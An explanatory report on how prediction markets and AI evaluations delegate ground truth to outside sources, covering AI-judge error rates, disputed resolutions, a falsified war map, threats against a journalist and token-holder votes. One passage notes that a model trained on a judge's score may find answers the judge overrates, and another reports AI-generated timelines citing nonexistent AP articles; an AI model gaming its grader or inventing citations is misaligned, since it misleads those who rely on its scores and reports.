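# Delegating Ground Truth to Outside Authorities in Forecasting and AI Oversight

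## What it means to let an outside authority decide the truth

Ground truth is the answer that a system treats as correct when it pays bets, scores forecasts, or trains and tests an AI model. Few systems can observe that answer directly, so most take it from an authority, which here means any outside party whose statement or ruling the system accepts as ground truth. The authority may be a newspaper, a statistics office, an expert panel, a court, a crowd of paid graders or another AI model.

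A prediction market is an exchange for contracts on future events. A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so traders and journalists read a price of 30 cents as a 30% probability. Two of the best-known exchanges are Kalshi, which the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates, and Polymarket, which settles its contracts on a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly). The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) puts trading on the prediction markets registered with the agency at more than $25 billion in 2025. Roughly 90% of Kalshi's volume is sports betting, according to the magazine Asterisk (2026).

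Other platforms collect forecasts without real-money betting. Metaculus asks its users for probabilities, combines them into a community prediction, and scores each forecaster once the outcome is known. Some of its tournaments carry cash prizes. Manifold runs a play-money market. On all of these platforms, a question's resolution is the final ruling that determines the scores or payouts.

AI developers need similar answers. To teach a model to recognise pedestrians, they need photographs with the pedestrians already marked, and to teach a chatbot to write better replies, they need people to say which of two replies is better. These answers are called labels, and developers often buy them from large numbers of online workers. Increasingly, they instead use an AI judge, a model that grades another model's outputs or its own. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and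 colleagues, 2025) describes AI judges as a cheap substitute for human graders at large scale, and notes that researchers commonly report the share of answers the judge marks correct as if it were the true score.

### From event to payout

An event happens, a source reports it, an adjudicator applies the question's wording to the report, and a payout, score or reward follows. *Augur* (2015), the design paper for a blockchain prediction market, gives the example of a market on the high temperature at San Francisco International Airport on April 10, 2018, as reported by the website Weather Underground. The temperature is the event. The website is the source, and its publisher may not know that anyone is betting on its figures. The participants who look up the figure and enter it are the adjudicators. The contract then pays whoever holds the winning shares, so a misprint on the website could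 change who gets paid.

The chain is shorter in image labelling, where the photograph is both the thing in question and the evidence, and the worker who looks at it is the adjudicator. For an AI judge, the event is the correctness of an answer, the source may be a reference solution or a document, and the consequence is a leaderboard rank or a training reward.

Adjudicators rule on a question's wording, which can differ from what most people took the question to mean. Polymarket warns traders that a market's rules, not its title, determine how it resolves, and it sometimes publishes additional context after trading has begun. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,549 such clarifications among 185,550 questions. Question writers also have to decide whether they are asking about a source's announcement itself or using the source only as a convenient measurement.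 Metaculus's example of the first kind is a question about when the World Health Organization will announce the end of a pandemic. Metaculus assumes that forecasters care about the true answer unless the question's author stresses otherwise.

Researchers can use one system's rulings to grade another system. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested AI models on 1,189 questions from Kalshi and treated Kalshi's own rulings as the correct answers. If Kalshi's staff had ruled wrongly on a question, a model that got the facts right would have been marked wrong.

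### Why operators hand the decision over

One reason to delegate is conflict of interest. An operator that both holds the traders' money and decides who wins can favour itself. The Augur paper names this as a central weakness of conventional markets, because traders must trust the operator to resolve them correctly. On Manifold, which does not delegate rulings to an outside authority, the person who writes a question also rules on it and may hold a position in it. Manifold's guidance lets moderators correct a blatantly wrong ruling but tells them to leave a defensible one alone, even if it is poorly defended. A creator who profits heavily from an ambiguous ruling normally gets a warning the first time.

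Expertise is another reason to delegate. For questions that it thinks could be among the most consequential on the site, Metaculus can appoint a Resolution Council, an individual or group with authority to decide the outcome. Volume matters at least as much. Metaculus rejects any question that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless it is important enough to justify the effort, and a developer with a million chatbot replies to grade cannot spend that long on each.

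Operators rarely delegate the whole process of deciding an outcome. According to Kalshi's *Market Outcomes*, the exchange takes its facts from a source named in the contract but makes the ruling itself. Polymarket also delegates the ruling, to anyone who posts a bond behind a proposed answer and, after repeated disputes, to a vote by holders of a crypto token. Delegation can also replace one interest with another. Gil (2026), in *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co*, reports that The Weather Company now supplies data to settle some of Kalshi's weather markets and shows Kalshi's probabilities in its own app and on its website. The partnership gives the company an interest in Kalshi's success, though not obviously in any particular weather result.

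### Forecasting the ruling

Once an authority fixes the outcome, a forecaster who wants a good score has to predict what the authority will rule. Let *p* be the probability that the event happens. The authority makes a false rejection when it rules No on an event that happened, and a false acceptance when it rules Yes on an event that did not. Then:

P(ruled yes) = *p*(1 − false rejection rate) + (1 − *p*)(false acceptance rate)

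Suppose an unlikely event has probability *p* = 0.02, and the authority has a false rejection rate of 0.02 and a false acceptance rate of 0.05. The probability that the event happens and the authority rules Yes is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. The probability that it doesn't happen and the authority still rules Yes is 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049. The total probability of a Yes ruling is therefore about 0.069, more than three times the probability of the event, and about 71% of it comes from the authority's errors. A trader who knew the event's true probability and sold Yes contracts at 3 cents, thinking them overpriced, would lose almost 4 cents a contract on average.

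The distortion is worst for rare events because the authority could then falsely accept nearly every case. A Yes ruling is more likely than the event when *p* is below the false acceptance rate divided by the sum of the two error rates, here 0.05/0.07, or about 71%, and less likely when *p* is above it.

Lee and colleagues apply the same equation to AI judges. In their illustration, a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. A model that is right 30% of the time would score 48%, and a model that is right 90% of the time would score 84%, so a real gap of 60 points shrinks to 36. Measured error rates can be lower and still distort results. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes an AI judge that compared pairs of reviewers' comments on scientific papers. It correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. If 2% of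 pairs were truly similar, a judge with those error rates would report nearly 5%.

Anyone who knows the error rates can run the equation backwards:

*p* = (P(ruled yes) − false acceptance rate) / (1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. The correction recovers the 2% in the example above, but when the true rate is that low, a small error in the assumed false acceptance rate can distort the result badly. If the analyst believes the false acceptance rate is 4% when it is really 5%, the corrected estimate is 3%, which is 1.5 times the true rate.

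A false acceptance rate of 5% is probably too pessimistic for most prediction markets. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (2026) found disputes in only 1,634 of 529,408 markets, or 0.31%. Disputes are an imperfect measure of error, since the challenger may be wrong and a bad ruling may go unchallenged, but the low rate suggests routine questions usually resolve without trouble. The rate varied widely by source, at 0.15% where a sports official supplied the result and 3.79% where the contract relied on entertainment-industry references such as box-office trackers, although the latter is based on just 18 disputes.

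In disputed markets, people can end up betting mainly on the ruling. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) identified 2,358 disputed markets on Polymarket, and in 2,347 of them trading continued within 24 hours of the first dispute. Not all of that trading was speculation about the ruling. In *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of the challenges they observed arose because somebody had proposed an answer too early, which can mean that the event was still open. People outside the market see only the price. In *Price as Focal Point*, Nechepurenko (2026) argues that donors, journalists and political insiders coordinate around such prices, and they have no easy way to tell how much of a 7% price reflects the event and how much reflects the expected ruling.

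### Honest error and gaming

The formula treats the authority's mistakes as random, and many are. Liu and colleagues list premature submissions, technical failures and good-faith misreadings of the rules as benign errors. Such errors can be large even when nobody is trying to exploit them. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an AI judge that monitored transaction agents in commercial use and caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns. A report of no faults from such a judge does not set an upper limit on the true number of faults.

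Gaming is different: somebody obtains a favourable ruling without making the underlying claim true. It pays when

chance of success × gain from the false ruling > cost of obtaining it

Liu and colleagues describe how an attacker could profit from a false ruling in a prediction market. Once the true outcome is clear, contracts on the losing side trade near zero, so an attacker can buy them cheaply before trying to push the ruling the wrong way. At 2 cents each, 100,000 contracts cost $2,000 and would pay $100,000 after a false ruling. If influencing the adjudicators costs another $10,000, the attack is profitable on average whenever its chance of success exceeds 12%. Polymarket's usual $750 bond for proposing an answer adds little to that cost, so the market relies on other people to notice a bad proposal and dispute it within two hours.

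Liu and colleagues want a stricter safeguard, under which any group able to force a false ruling must stand to lose at least as much as it could gain. Their proof assumes that somebody always reports a manipulated ruling and that a second, more trusted authority then punishes the right people, so the deterrent can be no more reliable than that second authority. They cite a March 2025 Polymarket contract, with about $7 million in trading, on whether Ukraine would agree to a US minerals deal before April. It resolved Yes although public evidence showed that no qualifying agreement existed.

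An attacker can also target the source instead of the adjudicator. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, cites evidence consistent with traders moving the price of Bitcoin during the short window that settles a bet on it. If traders do this, the wrong people get paid even though the source reports a real price and the adjudicator compares the numbers correctly.

A good track record can therefore mislead. Suppose an authority has made 300 rulings without a mistake while nobody had anything to gain from one. Ordinary statistics would put its error rate below about 1%. But the record comes entirely from cases in which the left side of the inequality was close to zero, so it doesn't show what the authority does when someone offers it $10,000, threatens it, or floods it with misleading evidence. The AI reviewer study notes that the Rogan–Gladen correction assumes constant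 error rates, and a stake can change them. Attackers can also ignore the thousands of football results and look for the one contract with loose wording and a single obscure source, so the average error rate matters less to them than the worst one.

Sometimes the pressure falls on people who never agreed to be authorities. Metaculus discourages questions that depend on a public figure saying particular words, such as a question about when a losing candidate will concede, because people under great pressure tend to use vague language. Kalshi bars employees of its source agencies, and anyone else who can influence the outcome, from trading the related contracts. Such a ban reduces the temptation to distort a figure, but it does little to stop an employee from trading through a friend's account or taking an outsider's bribe. The lasting form of the problem is capture, in which the people an authority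 judges, or those with money on its rulings, gain influence over it.

AI judges face a similar problem even without bribes. When developers use a judge's score as a training reward, the model being trained makes a very large number of attempts, each taking little compute, so it may find answers that the judge overrates even if each attempt has only a tiny chance of success.

### How the systems compare

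Outside authorities vary widely in how fast they rule and whether they allow appeals. Most Kalshi markets settle within about three hours of the outcome, according to Kalshi's *Market FAQs*, though late official data can delay them. Traders can request a settlement but cannot force one; DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* describes a committee of Kalshi's board that can make binding decisions in disputed cases. Metaculus has sole discretion over the final resolution of competition questions, but it sometimes reverses rulings that turn out to be wrong. In crowd labelling and AI judging, any appeal usually depends on whether the developer has paid for gold labels, which are more trusted and more expensive answers used to check the cheaper ones.

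| System | Who decides | Who has a stake | How fast | What appeal exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | Exchange staff, using the source named in the contract | Traders; the exchange | Usually about 3 hours | Board committee for disputed outcomes |
| Polymarket | Anyone who posts a bond; token holders after repeated disputes | Traders, including any who propose or vote | About 2 hours; 4–6 days after a dispute | Dispute with a matching bond; nothing above the vote |
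| Metaculus | Administrators or a Resolution Council | Forecasters seeking scores or prizes | No fixed time | Comment to administrators, who may re-resolve |
| Crowd labelling | Paid workers, often several per item | Workers paid by volume; the developer buying labels | Minutes to weeks | Relabelling or expert review, if the developer pays for it |
| AI judges | A model following the developer's instructions | The developer of the graded model | Seconds | Human review, if the developer arranges it |

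## News reports, official statements and maps as sources

PolymarketGuide's *Understanding Resolution Criteria* describes three usual rules for which evidence counts in resolving contracts on Polymarket, a prediction market. Some contracts name one source and exclude everything else. Others rely on a "consensus of credible reporting", meaning agreement among several independent and trustworthy news outlets. The rest combine the two, often with an official body as the primary source and the press as a fallback.

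A single named source, such as Weather Underground for temperatures, makes rulings quick and predictable, but errors in the source carry over to the payout. Press consensus suits events that no official body records promptly, such as a ceasefire or a celebrity's launch of a cryptocurrency. A rule that combines a primary source with press consensus protects traders if the primary source stops reporting, but works badly if the two conflict and the contract doesn't rank them.

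Polymarket's contract on the 2024 US presidential election avoided that problem. Fortune (2024) reported that the contract would resolve once the Associated Press (AP), Fox and NBC all called the election for the same candidate. If the three outlets never agreed, the market would stay open until the inauguration and pay out on whoever took office. The fallback was a later public event, so nobody would have to choose between competing reports. According to Cryptonewz (2024), nobody disputed the result.

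### What counts as a consensus

The contracts discussed below use the phrase "consensus of credible reporting" without defining it. The most detailed guidance comes from PolymarketGuide, whose *Welcome* page describes the site as an independent knowledge base. Because it is not Polymarket's own rulebook, it is better evidence of how people have applied the rule than of what Polymarket has promised.

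PolymarketGuide's *A Consensus of Credible Reporting* advises adjudicators to assess the outlets first. They should give priority to outlets with a record of factual reporting, such as AP and Reuters, and can check less familiar ones on two websites that rate the media for bias and reliability. Tabloids and sites that collect unverified claims count for little, and any number of them repeating a claim does not outweigh one credible report against it. Adjudicators should not treat silence from the credible outlets as agreement.

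The next step is to find out where each report came from. Suppose CNN reports that two governments have signed a deal, and nine other outlets publish articles citing CNN. A search turns up ten articles, but only one newsroom has checked the claim, and if CNN's informant was wrong, all ten articles are wrong together. The guide therefore treats them as one report unless the other outlets add their own sourcing or confirmation. (Crowds of human graders have a similar problem when they share the same blind spot.)

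The guide makes an exception for news agencies because they are often the original source of verified information. A single AP or Reuters report may be enough if it is clear, direct and free of speculation, and no other credible source contradicts it. That is a reason to trust the agency's report, but not to count ten newspapers carrying the same AP story as ten separate checks. If AP has made a mistake, the exception lets it through, which may be why the guide adds that some people prefer to wait for a second report.

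The adjudicator then compares the reporting with the contract. For example, articles saying that two governments are about to sign a deal do not establish that they signed it, and neither does a headline that its own article contradicts. The guide also recommends looking for agreement across the political spectrum, for instance among The New York Times, Reuters and Fox News. State-controlled outlets such as Russia's RT cannot settle a question alone. The evidence has to exist when somebody proposes the answer, so a premature proposal can fail even if it later turns out to be right.

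If credible sources disagree, there is no consensus, and the market will probably end up in dispute. Some contracts on wars and diplomacy set a stricter standard by requiring a "wide" or "overwhelming" consensus. According to PolymarketGuide's *Wide Consensus*, that may include statements from both governments that are party to an agreement.

People do not apply these steps uniformly. PolymarketGuide's *All Precedents*, an archive of past rulings, compares two 2025 contracts that allowed press consensus. Voters on the Detroit Grand Prix contract refused to accept news reports of the winner and waited for IndyCar's official results. A ruling on New York's Democratic mayoral primary relied on news reports and went undisputed, even though ranked-choice counting could still have changed the result. The archive notes that voters may use press consensus more freely when a market already trades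 near 99.8%. This saves time on obvious questions but lets the price influence the ruling it is supposed to predict.

### The Myrnohrad map edit

In mid-November 2025, Russian forces were on the outskirts of Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine. Polymarket had a contract on whether they would capture the town's intersection of Vatutina and Puhachova streets by 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on November 15. The contract relied on an online map from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank that charts the front lines.

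Struct, a site that lists Polymarket contracts and trades, reproduces the contract's rules. The intersection would count as captured if ISW's map shaded any part of it red, even if control was later lost. If the map became unavailable, the contract could rely on DeepState, a Ukrainian map, with press consensus as a last resort. These fallbacks did not apply if ISW's map was online but wrong, a case covered only by a note excluding "temporary glitches or errors in the map".

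Somebody with access to the map then shaded the intersection red, although there was no sign of a Russian advance. The market resolved Yes and paid the winners, and the shading disappeared. Accounts of the timing differ. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* says the false advance appeared on the map just before 10:48 UTC on November 15 (5:48 a.m. in Washington). The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) dates the edit to the night of November 15–16, Washington time, and says ISW removed it before normal work began on November 16. If 404 Media is right about when the edit appeared and ISW is right about when it was removed, the false advance was visible throughout a working day.

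Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that some bettors stood to profit by as much as 33,000%, which implies they bought Yes shares at about 0.3 cents each. At that return, a $100 bet would have made $33,000. Estimates of the total trading volume vary. Struct lists $289,000 and 576 traders for the intersection contract, while Responsible Statecraft gives $1.3 million. In Connecticut Public's *On online prediction markets, people place bets on the outcomes of real-life* (2025), the 404 Media reporter Matthew Gault puts the volume at $1.8 million and one of the biggest payouts at around $200,000. The larger totals may include related contracts, such as one on the capture of the whole town, which Struct lists separately with $1 million in volume. Volume includes money from both sides, so none of these totals is what the winners made.

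Traders had grounds to challenge the ruling. The contract included a note about temporary errors, and the PolymarketGuide archive describes a precedent under which data no longer counts if people suspect its source was hacked or manipulated. But Polymarket normally allows about two hours for a dispute, and Gault says nobody filed one in time. ISW publicly disowned the edit on November 17, after the market had paid out. The false shading only had to stay up until the dispute window closed, and that window was much shorter than ISW's daily cycle of revision and review.

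ISW apologised and explained that its map doesn't show the battlefield in real time. Its staff adjust the map during the day and may reverse their own changes. When editing begins, ISW now adds a note warning readers not to treat the map as that day's settled assessment. It replaces that note with another when the changes are final. The notes help an adjudicator tell a draft from a finished map, but they may not protect against an unauthorised edit at night, when the map could still carry the previous day's "final" note.

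According to Nasha Niva's *Institute for the Study of War Employee Edited Combat Map* (2025), Polymarket made a more direct change in a later market on Myrnohrad, requiring the relevant shading to remain on the map through the next full cycle of daily updates. The November edit would not have met this requirement if, as ISW states, staff removed it before the next day's work began.

The motive for the edit is less clear than many headlines suggest. On November 18, ISW removed one geospatial researcher's name from its list of map creators and its website. A source familiar with the incident indicated to Responsible Statecraft that ISW had fired the researcher, but ISW did not confirm a dismissal or an internal investigation. The removal suggests that ISW connected this person with the edit. There is no public evidence that whoever made the edit had placed a bet, taken a bribe or known about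 the contract. Militarnyi's *In November, an ISW Analyst Manipulated the Situation in Myrnohrad* presents manipulation as fact in its headline, but acknowledges in the text that nobody knows whether the employee's actions were directly related to betting.

An innocent mistake is still hard to believe, because the edit covered the intersection named in a contract that was about to expire and disappeared after the payout. Some traders suspect an earlier case. On October 29, shortly before another market resolved, ISW's map showed Russia in control of a railway in Kupiansk, while two competing maps did not. This is much weaker evidence, because mapmakers often disagree about a moving front line and losing bettors have a reason to suspect fraud.

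ISW had not agreed to act as an authority for bettors. It told 404 Media that it strongly objected to this use of its maps, and its *Fair Use and Attribution Policy* (2026) now forbids using them for "markets and speculative markets". Meduza's *Ukrainian war-tracking project DeepState accuses crypto prediction platform Polymarket* reports that the team behind DeepState, the contract's backup map, protested in November 2025 when a tool for Polymarket traders displayed its map without permission. By then, Polymarket had nearly 100 active markets on the war, with almost $100 million at stake. A usage policy may give ISW a legal argument, but it can't physically prevent a contract from citing a public web page.

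### The threats to Emanuel Fabian

On March 10, 2026, during Iran's war with Israel and the United States, an explosion shook the area around Beit Shemesh, a city near Jerusalem. Emanuel Fabian, The Times of Israel's military correspondent, reported on the paper's liveblog that a missile had hit open ground and injured nobody. He cited rescue services and video of the blast.

Fabian did not know that Polymarket had a contract on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. Under its rules, an intercepted missile did not count as a strike, even if its debris landed in Israel and caused damage. Yes would win if a warhead had hit the ground, but No could still win if the explosion came from the remains of an intercepted missile.

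In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill*, Fabian (2026) describes how people who had apparently bet on No tried to get the report changed. The first emails politely asked Fabian to change "missile" to "interceptor debris" or "missile fragments". Then a forged screenshot circulated in which Fabian appeared to agree to the correction. Another journalist passed on a request from an acquaintance. The acquaintance turned out to have bet on Polymarket, and offered that journalist a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian.

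Early on March 15, a man calling himself Haim began sending threats over WhatsApp. He wrote that Fabian was about to cost his group $900,000 and that they would spend at least as much "to finish you". He gave details about Fabian's neighbourhood and family and counted down the minutes to a deadline. Fabian refused to change the report and gave a statement to the police, who opened an investigation. Polymarket condemned the threats on March 16 and later announced that it had banned the accounts of everyone involved and would pass their information to the authorities. Its spokesperson did not answer The Times of Israel's questions about whether the company knew of similar incidents or could take measures to prevent them.

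Accounts of the money also differ. Fabian writes that people had wagered more than $14 million on the March 10 outcome. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026), which carries The Washington Post's account, reports that about $200,000 was at stake at the end of that day and that bettors wagered another $7 million during the dispute. One trader stood to win $1.6 million if the market resolved Yes, and two others about $400,000 each if it resolved No. The $900,000 figure comes only from Haim's messages.

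According to the Post's figures, most of the money was bet after Fabian had published his report. The incentive to corrupt the report could therefore grow from almost nothing on Tuesday to millions by the weekend, and the dispute over it helped to raise the stakes. Changing the report would have been easy. Fabian told the Post that he had considered giving in because the detail "doesn't really matter", but decided that the bettors would come back with other demands if it worked.

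The bettors had some grounds for their factual question. The Israeli military's daily report mentioned no missile strikes on March 10, and when the Post asked on March 16, a military spokesperson had nothing to add. Fabian was confident that it was a warhead because of the size of the explosion and because the military had told him so. He also said he would not usually follow up on such a detail after a minor blast. Under the contract, a great deal depended on a distinction that most of his readers had no reason to care about.

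### When official statements and press reports conflict

Venezuela's presidential election of July 28, 2024 exposed a weakness in the combined rule. With 80% of votes counted, the electoral council reported 51.2% for President Nicolás Maduro and 44.2% for Edmundo González, according to Argus Media's *Venezuela claims Maduro wins disputed election* (2024). The council was aligned with Maduro, and independent exit polls showed González ahead, according to GZERO Media's *Who actually won in Venezuela?*. GZERO Media's *US declares Edmundo González rightful winner of Venezuela election* reports that the opposition claimed González had won by a large margin. The US government recognised him as the winner four days after the vote, while Brazil, Mexico and Colombia asked for detailed tallies.

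Polymarket's contract named "official information from Venezuela" as the primary source but added that a consensus of credible reporting would "also suffice", and it had no rule for what would happen if the two disagreed. Maduro's price rose to 95% after the official announcement, according to Rekt's *Hedging Bets*. It then fell to 75% on August 2 and 57% on August 5, according to the essay *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful* (2024). The market, on which $6.15 million had been bet, resolved in González's favour on August 6 after a dispute.

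The essay's author thought that Maduro had almost certainly lost the election, but would probably have resolved the market in his favour because the contract called official information "primary". A defender of the actual ruling could answer that "also suffice" gave press reports equal standing, and that a council loyal to one candidate is a poor judge of whether he won. But many news reports described the result as disputed, which is different from a consensus that González had won, and PolymarketGuide's current guidance treats disagreement among sources as a failure to reach consensus. The ruling may have fit the true election result better than it fit the contract's wording.

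Two other platforms, Manifold and Metaculus, resolved their questions to Maduro. Manifold's question was about whom the electoral council would declare the winner, so the answer was Maduro whether or not the count was honest. Metaculus accepted official results "or other credible sources". Two forecasters with the same beliefs about the election could have had opposite results depending on where they bet. A later Polymarket contract on Venezuela's leadership, which Struct reproduces, ranks its sources more clearly. Information from the UN-recognised government comes first, and the UN and the press count only if that government does not clearly state who is head of state.

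A different problem arises when an official claims that something happened and nobody independently confirms it, as with the disputed conversation between US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping in March 2026. Polymarket had a contract, with $12 million in volume, on whether the two would talk that month. According to Struct, a meeting in person or a conversation by phone or video counted as a talk, and the only source for resolving the contract was a consensus of credible reporting.

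In mid-March, a reporter asked Trump whether he had discussed the Iran war with Xi. Deccan Chronicle's *Trump says he's discussed Mideast war with China's president* (2026) quotes his answer, "I have", and notes that he gave no specifics about the discussion. Accurate quotes from any number of outlets would establish only that he made the claim. His answer also left unclear whether the two men had spoken directly or exchanged messages through their staff.

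*Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026) reports that Chinese state media, which often cover calls between the two leaders, never confirmed a conversation in March. Denver7 reported that the Chinese government had published its own account of a call the previous month. The price of Yes still reached 96.5% on March 29, apparently because a large token holder had announced a Yes vote. Polymarket then clarified that there was no consensus of credible reporting. Dozens of voters switched sides, and the market resolved No.

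The following month, Trump told reporters that he had not spoken with Xi about the war, according to NDTV's *Trump Says He Hasn't Spoken With Xi Jinping On Iran War*. This supports the ruling but does not prove it, because the contract covered conversations on any subject. It also shows why a participant's word can be poor evidence, since Trump had now given both answers.

Under a consensus rule of this kind, a market resolves No unless news reports agree that the event happened. If two leaders hold a secret call and no journalist learns of it, the market resolves No even though the call took place. The rule therefore reduces false Yes resolutions but increases false No resolutions, especially for private events.

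### What makes a source easy to game

In the Myrnohrad case, one person with editing rights could apparently create the evidence needed to settle the contract. The bettors in the Fabian case also focused on one person, although he had an editor and there was other evidence of the explosion. Manipulating the 2024 US election contract would have required false calls from three separate news organisations, which is harder to arrange and much harder to hide. Adding sources helps only if they check the facts independently. A second map that copied ISW's shading, for example, would have repeated the false advance.

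Sources that revise their work create another risk, because a contract can settle permanently on a provisional version. Staff at ISW expected to revise their map, just as a liveblog reporter expects to update early reports. Contracts can reduce this risk by waiting to settle. The PolymarketGuide archive describes an earthquake contract that stays open for 24 hours after a qualifying quake because the US Geological Survey often revises its magnitudes. Waiting delays payment to honest winners, and it only helps if somebody corrects the error during the delay.

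People guard information more carefully when they think more depends on it. A think tank that makes maps for journalists and officials has little reason to guard against an employee who might profit by changing one street corner on a map, and a reporter covering a harmless explosion won't usually investigate which part of the missile landed. Telling sources about the bets would let them tighten their controls, but it would also alert their staff that a small change could be valuable. Fabian worries that other journalists might accept a share of the winnings.

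Relying on a source is riskier when few outsiders can check the event, because a false report may go uncorrected for a long time and even an honest source may be unable to prove that it is right. Thousands of people can compare a reported football score with what they saw, but hardly anyone can safely inspect a contested intersection, and only a few officials know whether two presidents have spoken by phone.

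Commercial ties could also weaken the independence of the press. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Problem with Binding News and Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that Polymarket and Kalshi have made deals with publishers including CNN, CNBC and Dow Jones since November 2025. The financial terms remain largely undisclosed. Like The Weather Company's partnership with Kalshi, these deals give publishers an interest in the platforms' success, but they are not evidence that any publisher has changed a report to affect a bet. Devor's critical article appeared in Barron's, whose publisher, Dow Jones, has a data-sharing partnership with Polymarket.

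An attacker may not need to influence a newsroom if adjudicators accept a citation without opening it, as the forged email from Fabian suggests. Fabricated evidence can also appear without an attacker. Columbia Journalism Review reports that researchers examined AI-generated news timelines on 152 Polymarket markets. In almost a third of the markets with such annotations, they found links attributed to AP that did not lead to real AP articles. Someone who only counted the citations could wrongly conclude that several news sources agreed.

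### The case for press consensus

Most questions don't run into this problem. Polymarket told Devor that only 0.21% of its markets had gone to a token-holder vote over the previous 12 months. Relying on press consensus also saves the platform work, because journalists already check the events for their readers. Press consensus can cover events that no official agency records, and gives adjudicators an alternative when the official agency is dishonest.

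Commenters on the Venezuela essay disagreed about how much ambiguous resolutions matter. One estimated that Polymarket had 3 to 10 a year among more than 1,000 markets, or roughly 0.3% to 1%. Another argued that even 5% would be tolerable, since traders could allow for the risk in their prices. The essayist replied that the ambiguous cases are concentrated among controversial events, where a trustworthy answer would be most useful. When a market resolves cleanly, people can usually learn the answer elsewhere.

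A low dispute rate is reassuring to someone who bets on many ordinary questions, but much less so to someone who wants to know who won a contested election. The 0.21% figure also leaves out the Myrnohrad ruling, which no trader disputed in time.

Requiring press consensus would probably have prevented that payout, since one unexplained map change is not independent confirmation from several newsrooms. But international news agencies rarely report the capture of a single intersection. If Russian troops had taken it on November 15, a contract that relied on press consensus might well have resolved No.

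## Votes by token holders

Someone has to apply a contract's wording to the evidence that newspapers and maps supply. When users of Polymarket's international platform can't agree on an outcome, the holders of a crypto token called UMA vote on it. Polymarket adopted this system in 2022. According to *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026), relying on outside token holders strengthened the company's argument that it ran a decentralised offshore system beyond the CFTC's jurisdiction. Polymarket's newer US platform doesn't use UMA, but Devor reports that the international one accounts for the vast majority of the company's trading.

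### From proposal to ruling

After a proposer posts an answer with the usual $750 bond, anyone can dispute it within two hours by posting a matching bond. The first dispute opens a second round, with a new proposal and another two-hour window. NexusFi explains that this reset lets a correct proposer replace a bad answer and stops one frivolous dispute from delaying the payout for days. The first disputed proposal still goes to a token vote, but the result doesn't bind the market, according to OpenZeppelin (2026), a security firm that audited the software connecting Polymarket to UMA. If someone disputes the second proposal too, the market waits for a binding token vote.

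Both sides then have 24 to 48 hours to argue their case on UMA's Discord chat server. To vote, holders must stake their tokens by locking them in UMA's contract. Each staked token carries one vote. Voters submit encrypted votes during the first 24 hours and reveal them during the next 24, so nobody can see which side is ahead before choosing. Besides Yes and No, they can answer "too early" or, rarely, choose an even split that pays 50 cents on every share.

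A vote's result is valid under UMA's *DVM 2.0* only if at least 5 million tokens take part and 65% of the staked tokens back the same answer. A vote that falls short moves to the next round, and after four failed rounds UMA's rules allow it to be deleted.

The winner of a dispute recovers their $750 bond and takes half of the loser's, or $375. A disputer with no bet on the market therefore profits on average only if their probability of winning, *w*, is above two-thirds, because $375*w* must be greater than $750(1 − *w*). UMA keeps the other half of the losing bond. If the disputer received all of it, a dishonest proposer who was about to be caught could dispute the proposal from a second account and lose nothing.

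Voters have money at risk too. Anyone who votes for the losing answer, or doesn't vote, forfeits 0.1% of their staked tokens, which UMA shares among the voters on the winning side. At the May 2026 price of 51 cents, someone with 100,000 staked tokens would lose about $51. UMA deliberately set the penalty low. It pays a separate income to everyone who stakes, and estimated that the penalties would roughly cancel this income for somebody who got every vote wrong.

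### Why voters might tell the truth

UMA's software checks votes against each other because it can't check them against the facts. The hope is that voters will settle on the truth because it is the easiest answer to coordinate on. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people who cannot communicate often make the same choice by picking the one that stands out. If 100 strangers are each offered a prize for matching the majority's answer about who won last night's football match, most will name the real winner. Someone who wanted to lie would need a reason to expect most of the others to tell the same lie.

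*Augur* describes an earlier system built on this idea. Holders of its token, Reputation, stake tokens on the outcome they believe occurred, and Augur transfers the stakes of those who disagree with the final consensus to those who agree with it. People who dispute an answer must post progressively larger bonds. The process slows down as the bonds grow, which gives honest holders time to raise money for the next one.

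If a bond reaches 2.5% of all Reputation tokens, Augur splits into one version for each possible outcome. Holders have up to 60 days to move their tokens into one of them. The designers expected traders to abandon any version that had accepted a false outcome, which would make its tokens worthless. An attacker with most of the tokens could control the false version, but couldn't force honest holders to join it. UMA doesn't let dissenters split off in this way, so the majority's answer determines the payout for everyone.

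Paying people to match the majority also has a basic weakness. Let *q* be the probability, in one voter's opinion, that Yes will win the vote. For a voter with stake *S*, the expected penalties are:

Voting Yes: 0.001 × *S* × (1 − *q*)

Voting No: 0.001 × *S* × *q*

Voting Yes has the lower expected loss whenever *q* is above one-half. The true answer appears in neither expression, and it matters only if the voter expects other people to vote for it. Winners also receive a share of the losers' tokens, which strengthens the incentive to vote for the answer expected to win. Voters therefore gain by voting honestly if everyone expects honest votes, but by voting for the false answer if everyone expects it to win.

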